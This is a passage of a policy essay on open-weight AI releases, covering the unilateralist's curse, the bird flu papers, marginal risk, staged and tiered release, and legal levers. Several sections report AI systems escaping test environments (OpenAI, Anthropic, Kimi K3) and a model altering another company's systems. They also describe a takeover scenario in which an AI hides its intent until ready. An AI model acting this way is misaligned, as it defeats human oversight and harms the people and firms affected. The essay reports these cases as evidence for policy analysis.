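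Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to the judgment of others before acting alone. If 19 competent developers have looked at similar evidence and decided not to release, the twentieth should suspect that it has missed something. If release required a majority of the 20, independent mistakes would lead to a wrong release less than one time in a billion, though shared mistakes would make the real figure far higher. The lone developer is sometimes right, however, and deferring to the others would then block a good release. The curse also works in reverse, since a single member with a veto may stop a useful project.

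### The bird flu papers

Scientists tried to withhold dangerous details of bird flu research in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

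That December, a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended publishing the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists and health officials who needed those details would get them privately. In January, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year.

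The board reversed its advice in March 2012, partly because of new information. It voted unanimously to support publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier had explained that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and the board now thought the papers would not immediately help someone cause harm. It had also heard that knowing the mutations could help officials spot dangerous strains in nature.

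The plan to share the details privately had also proved impractical, because nobody had a system for deciding who should see them and laws on exports and freedom of information hindered it. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February had already favoured full publication after a delay. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

Restraint was possible for those months because very few people had to agree. There were two research groups and two journals, and the US government had helped fund both projects. An AI developer can upload its weights in an afternoon without going through a journal. The review also came late, since Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. Private sharing might have worked if the system for it had been built in advance, and AI developers could build a similar system for researchers who need deep access to a dangerous model.

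No outbreak is known to have resulted from the papers, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was wise, since a small risk usually doesn't lead to harm. Repeating the experiments also took a well-equipped laboratory and rare skills. Publishing a model's weights could be riskier, because the weights themselves provide some of the skill.

### Amodei's position and the charge of self-interest

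In his July statement, Amodei opposes banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, because would-be attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Instead, Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would have to apply worldwide. He thinks China might agree to some of this because biological weapons threaten it too.

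Critics suspect that this would also suit Anthropic's business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware for its article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many views on AI safety are "very genuinely held". But he also described companies like Anthropic and OpenAI as vulnerable to cheaper rivals when they want to raise money from the public. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says that has never been his goal.

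The effects of his proposal are easier to judge than his motives. A realistic test of an open model must assume that users will remove its safeguards. An open model with a dangerous skill would therefore fail, while a closed model with the same skill might pass because its developer can monitor and block users. Alexander calls Anthropic's support for harmless open models ambiguous for a similar reason, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Mandatory testing could therefore keep the most capable open models off the market without an explicit ban. That would benefit Anthropic, but it also follows from the safety argument if the danger is real.

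The recent caution of Chinese developers is useful evidence because DeepSeek and Z.ai built their reputations on publishing weights and have little to gain from exaggerating the risk. They aren't trying to protect Anthropic's sales, though they may be responding to their own government.

### Danger inside closed laboratories

Some people think the dispute over open weights distracts from a worse danger, because the most capable models exist first inside closed laboratories. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes escapes from internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, which keeping the weights private did not prevent. Amodei's greatest fear also concerns closed models. He thinks the most dangerous one may be trained in secret for an authoritarian government's army and police.

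One advantage of open models is that many people probe each new version. Criminals try to misuse it and researchers study it, so its dangers have a good chance of coming to light while they are still modest. A laboratory could make a much larger advance in private. Alexander makes a related distinction between misuse and an AI takeover. He argues that misuse by hackers gives society a warning, but a superintelligent AI that wanted to take power would hide its intention until it was ready. He therefore wants safety advocates to save their political influence for preventing a takeover.

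The danger inside laboratories is a strong reason to inspect them, but it doesn't make releasing a dangerous model safe. Open models can also misbehave on their own. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to attack other companies' websites. OpenAI could at least shut down its agents once it discovered what they had done. If a downloaded model did the same on someone else's computer, Moonshot would have no way to stop it and might never find out.

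## Deciding when weights should be released

Moonshot can't shut down a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, so it has to decide which risks are acceptable before it publishes the weights. Few people want every model closed or every model open, but people disagree about how dangerous a model must be before its developer holds it back, how long the developer should wait, and whether a government should have a say.

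### Marginal risk

A criminal can use an open model to write a fraudulent email, but he could also write it himself or ask a closed model. The marginal risk of a release is only the risk it adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. In February 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and more than 20 colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. For an open model that is good at hacking, the steps might go like this:

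1. Identify the threat. A ransomware gang uses the model to break into hospitals and lock their records.
2. Assess the existing risk. Gangs already do this with skilled people, ordinary hacking tools and closed models.
3. Assess the existing defences. Hospitals install fixes and keep backups, and some of them do it slowly.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Does the gang break into more hospitals, or spend less on each, than it would without this model?
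5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the added risk. They can repair the flaws but can't withdraw the model.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For example, the estimate may assume that the gang can afford the chips to run the model.

Kapoor and his colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found too little research to tell how much risk open models added. Experts disagreed partly because their studies covered different steps. The evidence varied by type of harm. Open image generators had clearly made it easier to create fake sexual images of real people, but the group knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models to find software flaws automatically.

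Five months later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reached a similar view in a report that President Biden had ordered. It found that the evidence did not show that restrictions on open weights were necessary, but did not rule out a need for them in the future. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

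This advice was sensible for models that could hardly hack, but the best open models now trail closed ones in hacking by only months, and investigators have documented attacks that used DeepSeek's models. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. Some of the monitoring happens anyway, since CAISI tests leading Chinese models, but the United States still has no settled procedure for acting on a worrying result.

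### If a rival would release anyway

Suppose publishing a model would lead to $20 million of fraud a month, and a rival will publish an equally capable model five months later. After that, criminals could use the rival's model, so most of the later fraud would happen anyway. If *h* is the harm per month and *m* is the number of months until the rival's release, the first release adds about

*h* × *m* = $20 million × 5 = $100 million.

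The rival's model would also have provided most of the later benefits. If the first model brings benefits of *b* and harms of *h* a month, and the rival would release its model *m* months later, the net effect of releasing the first model is about (*b* − *h*) × *m*. A shorter wait for the rival makes the decision matter less, but it can't make a harmful release beneficial. A developer who says somebody else will publish anyway still has to show that *b* is larger than *h*.

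But some benefits may last longer than *m* months. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably push users towards Chinese models without slowing China. If people build on whichever good model comes first, a five-month lead could affect which models they use for years.

The rival's release is also uncertain. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it comes after five months and a 30% chance that no equal model appears for five years. The expected wait is then 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 60, or 21.5 months, and the expected harm is $430 million. Most of that harm comes from the less likely five-year wait, so a developer who is fairly sure that a rival will soon match its model can still badly underestimate the harm if it ignores that possibility.

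The main objection to this reasoning is that every developer can use it. If a new open model appears every five months and each raises monthly harm by 10%, no single release looks very important. But after twelve releases, or five years, monthly harm is about 3.1 times its original level (1.1¹²). Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

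A stricter approach would compare every model with what people could do on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2025. That would be unfair to a single developer, who can't prevent the harm that other companies' models already make possible. It makes more sense for a government, which can restrain many developers at once and so has some control over the total harm.

### Release by stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the largest one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University found that readers considered the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest model's. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

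Staging gave researchers time to study the smaller versions first, but OpenAI didn't fully control the timetable, because in August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the largest model. GPT-2 also turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode doesn't show whether staging would work for a dangerous model.

Developers can also stage a release by audience. Z.ai had its security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered it as a service, and published the weights last. SmarterX describes a similar plan from Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Under that plan, access starts with a monitored service and widens only when the evidence supports it.

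During the monitored stage, a developer can see what people try to do and can still stop them. But a trial without serious misuse is weak evidence about a much larger release. If none of 10,000 users attempts serious misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, using the rule of three for a 95% confidence bound. If 3 million people then download the model, up to 900 of them might misuse it. The trial would also miss criminals who wait for the weights to be released before misusing the model.

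### Release by tiers

In *Beyond the Binary* (completed in July 2025 and reissued in February 2026), the Centre for Future Generations proposes a tiered system in which the evidence about a model's risks determines how openly its developer releases it. The think tank objects that one company can, after hardly any evaluation, freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. It also warns against treating all open models alike. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times larger than others.

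Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies without safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted researchers or approved users |
| Red | The model crosses the framework's red line for a particular danger, such as cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend the release and reassess |

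The condition for the green zone is demanding because the developer has to consider the worst copy that someone else might make. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework can do little, and other people have to strengthen their defences.

A developer could also publish a different model from the one it sells. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want the law to require large laboratories to release small "analog" models, trained similarly to their largest models and distilled from them. Researchers could study the small model's internal workings without the developer publishing the large one. This would suit much of the safety research that already uses small models, but it would reveal less about dangers that appear only at the frontier.

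### When a delay gives defenders enough time

In hacking, the lag of four to seven months gives defenders time to repair the flaws that a closed model finds, without anyone having to impose a delay. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly they make the repairs. The first two rows below use invented repair rates, and the third uses the half-life of 358 days reported for flaws in third-party software components.

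| Time to repair half of the flaws | Unrepaired after 4 months | Unrepaired after 7 months | Time until 95% are repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6% | 0.7% | 4 months |
| 90 days | 39% | 19% | 13 months |
| 358 days | 79% | 66% | 4 years |

An organisation that repairs half of its known flaws every month can therefore fix most of them before an open model catches up. If it started with 200, it would have about 12 left after four months and one or two after seven. An organisation that depends on slow suppliers would still have well over 100.

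Defenders also have to know about the flaws. If only a few companies can use the closed model for its first two months, everyone else has two to five months instead of four to seven. Even the fastest organisation in the table would then have 24% of its flaws left in the worst case.

A developer can add a delay of its own, but a short one may not achieve much. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was long enough to repair 28% of flaws at the fastest rate in the table and less than 3% at the slowest. A longer delay helps only until a rival publishes something equivalent, so if the rival waits one month, defenders gain only that month even if the developer waits six.

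A delay of a few months before releasing weights would be too short to protect against biological weapons. Britain approved the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine nearly 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and that was exceptionally fast. Defenders could prepare earlier by stockpiling masks or screening orders for synthetic DNA, but checking whether they have done so would be better than relying on a fixed delay.

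### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026. It's unusual because one of the two organisations behind it, Z.ai, publishes powerful weights and would have to hold some back if it followed the rules strictly. The framework covers only open-weight models near the frontier, and asks developers to judge four things together:

- The deployment environment is where people use the model and what controls apply there. After a release, it could be a hospital, a bank or a criminal's basement.
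- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of the original developer.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do at its worst, after a well-resourced group has retrained it.
- Societal resilience is how well people can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better cybersecurity.

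A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year and acceptable in three years, after defences have improved.

Tse and colleagues set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. Suppose society can absorb ten successful attacks a year. If a closed model's monitoring stops 90% of attempts, its developer can tolerate 100 attempts. Nobody monitors an open model, so its limit is ten attempts. To pass, an open model therefore has to be much less useful to attackers.

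The framework gives no numbers for any of this. Developers make an overall judgment, and Tse and colleagues accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. That is a serious weakness when the most optimistic developer decides what the public can download.

The framework also bases the amount of checking on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified checks. As closed models improve, a model with the same hacking skill could move from the first group to the last without becoming less harmful. The review of cumulative risk is supposed to catch this, but developers carry out that review themselves.

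The framework's list of risks that open release makes worse does not include loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open release worsens this risk, and promise to add it if evidence appears. The danger lines they adopt from a companion framework still include loss of control.

Publishing a model's weights probably doesn't make the model more likely to disobey. But if a downloaded model does disobey, its developer can't shut it down. Waiting for evidence of disobedience is also risky, because that evidence might come from a model that people have already downloaded.

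### How the law treats open models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models, respect copyright and summarise their training data. Developers who publish a model's weights and architecture under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Switzerland's Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below that threshold.

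Above the limit, developers of both open and closed models must test for serious risks and report serious incidents. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the EU's code of practice recognises that developers of open models can't easily monitor misuse after release, and encourages safeguards before release and clear warnings to users.

Tse and colleagues note that somebody who modifies a model becomes its legal provider if the changes significantly affect its capabilities or risks. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggested applying this rule when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is more than three times the computing used to pre-train the largest Olmo 3 model. Someone who strips out safeguards with $100 of rented computing would fall far below that threshold, so a measure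 based on computing misses the most worrying modifications.

The White House's voluntary review excludes open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the unpublished text states that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. Officials told companies in August that the review might include open models later, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

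In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues against excluding open-weight models from the review. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. He writes that it makes little sense to require less testing of 1.2 because more people will be able to copy it.

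Critics reply that users can remove an open model's safeguards, so reviewing them would be pointless. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models. I think a better answer is to review the model without its safeguards and then decide whether the developer should publish it.

The exclusion is easier to defend for Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, says a framework that relies on voluntary cooperation was never suited to them. CAISI can test Chinese models once they are public, but by then anyone can download them. MacCarthy would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, partly to give Washington leverage in talks with China.

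The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, introduced in Congress on 27 August 2026 according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), would have the Commerce Department support the adoption of American open models. Rep. Gabe Evans's office, which announced that the bill had passed the House Energy and Commerce Committee, says the department would also publicly compare these models with ones from "foreign adversaries" on cost, capabilities and other measures. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the bill's supporters of double standards because the bill would also require regular announcements about the risks of foreign models. Such announcements could help a hospital choose a model, but they would come too late to affect a developer's decision to release it.

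### Points of control after release

Once the weights are public, governments can still put pressure on the companies that help people find and run them.

| Point of control | What it can do | How a determined user gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting platform | Remove the model and known altered copies | Download it first, or find it elsewhere |
| Cloud provider | Refuse to run the model or serve suspicious customers | Use private chips or a foreign provider |
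| Chip exports | Make the largest models harder to run in some countries | Use a smaller model or rent chips abroad |
| Licence | Let the developer sue a business that breaks the terms | Ignore the terms |

Licences are probably the weakest of these. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on use often disappear when people upload altered copies, and *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models despite an explicit ban.

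MacCarthy puts more faith in platforms and cloud companies. He answers the objection that a ban would stop only law-abiding users by pointing out that people say the same about gun control, and governments still ban guns to good effect. Without Hugging Face or a large cloud provider, many people would never find or run a dangerous model, especially the largest ones, which need dozens of advanced chips.

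The comparison with guns is imperfect because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them a thousand times for almost nothing. A ban on hosting would stop many casual offenders but few professional ones, who would need only one surviving copy. Enforcing the ban would also require cloud companies to inspect their customers' files, and privacy is one of the main reasons hospitals choose open models.

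The Trump administration considered a milder rule in 2025, according to Axios, that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Such a rule might work like a ban, because nobody can guarantee that a model has no hidden behaviours. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also described sanctions as "on the table".

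Export controls work much better on closed models. In June, a Commerce Department order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Khawam explains. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that access to Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, and that the order was a letter the government never published. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that it isn't clear what counts as an export when the weights stay in the United States and foreigners only send requests.

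Such a letter could not have disabled a model that users had already downloaded. The forum post *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting weights covered certain closed models but excluded published ones. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration wasn't enforcing those controls on models. Extending export controls to open models would mean checking who downloads them, which an article in Just Security says would destroy the core of open access.

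China has more power over Chinese models because it can stop developers before they publish. In July, Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about limits that could cover sending weights abroad. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* interprets the export controls China proposed in October as a sign that Beijing can stop the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

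An American law against publishing weights might also violate the right to free speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999, partly because programmers use code to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. The same argument is harder to make for weights because people can't read them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway, which would presumably mean clear criteria and quick access to a court.

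### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

Closed laboratories could also receive antitrust protection in return for publishing weights. They want to cooperate on safety, but according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), they fear that regulators would treat cooperation between competitors as a breach of antitrust law. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes letting laboratories cooperate on security threats, including distillation by Chinese companies, without antitrust liability. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation.

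A release schedule would help businesses plan. The institute, a conservative think tank, says Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. It thinks American models are downloaded less partly because they are released so irregularly. Several companies could then host the same American model and compete on price, as they already do with Chinese ones.

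The proposal depends on finding models that are good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to expose the laboratories' trade secrets. The institute admits that few models would meet all three conditions. The leading Chinese open model is only about three months behind the frontier, so an American one would have to be even closer to beat it. If frontier models have dangerous hacking skills by then, an honest evaluator might reject every model that customers would prefer to the Chinese ones. The laboratories would then keep their antitrust protection without publishing anything, or the evaluator would come under heavy pressure to approve a model.

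A laboratory could also decline the deal. It has little reason to accept if publishing a model would cost it $500 million in sales and the right to cooperate is worth $100 million.

### More examiners, but nobody to stop

Oversight and openness complement each other when outsiders examine a model before its weights are released or check official claims about it afterwards. CAISI and SaferAI could both test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission. If a company's auditor says an open model is harmless, a university can repeat the tests and publicly disagree.

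Public oversight and openness conflict when examiners find something dangerous in a model. Openness lets more people examine the model, but it leaves no single party that a government can order to stop its use. The European Commission could order a developer to withdraw an open model, and the developer could obey within an hour, but everyone who had downloaded the model would still have it.

The size of this trade-off depends on the order of events. In the earlier invented example, an overseer had a 0.9 chance of seeing a danger, 0.8 of judging it correctly, 0.7 of acting and 0.9 of succeeding, or about 45% overall. Suppose open release raises the first two chances to 0.98 and 0.9 because so many people examine the model, but lowers the last to 0.1 because copies are everywhere. The chance of preventing the harm falls to

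0.98 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 6%.

If a developer instead gave the same examiners full access before publishing the weights, the last probability would stay at 0.9 and the total would rise to about 56%. The real gain would be smaller, because a few hundred vetted researchers can't fully replace everyone who might examine a public model. But whether the examination comes before or after release matters much more than the number of examiners. Even if everyone recognised the danger after release, the chance of preventing the harm would be only 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%.
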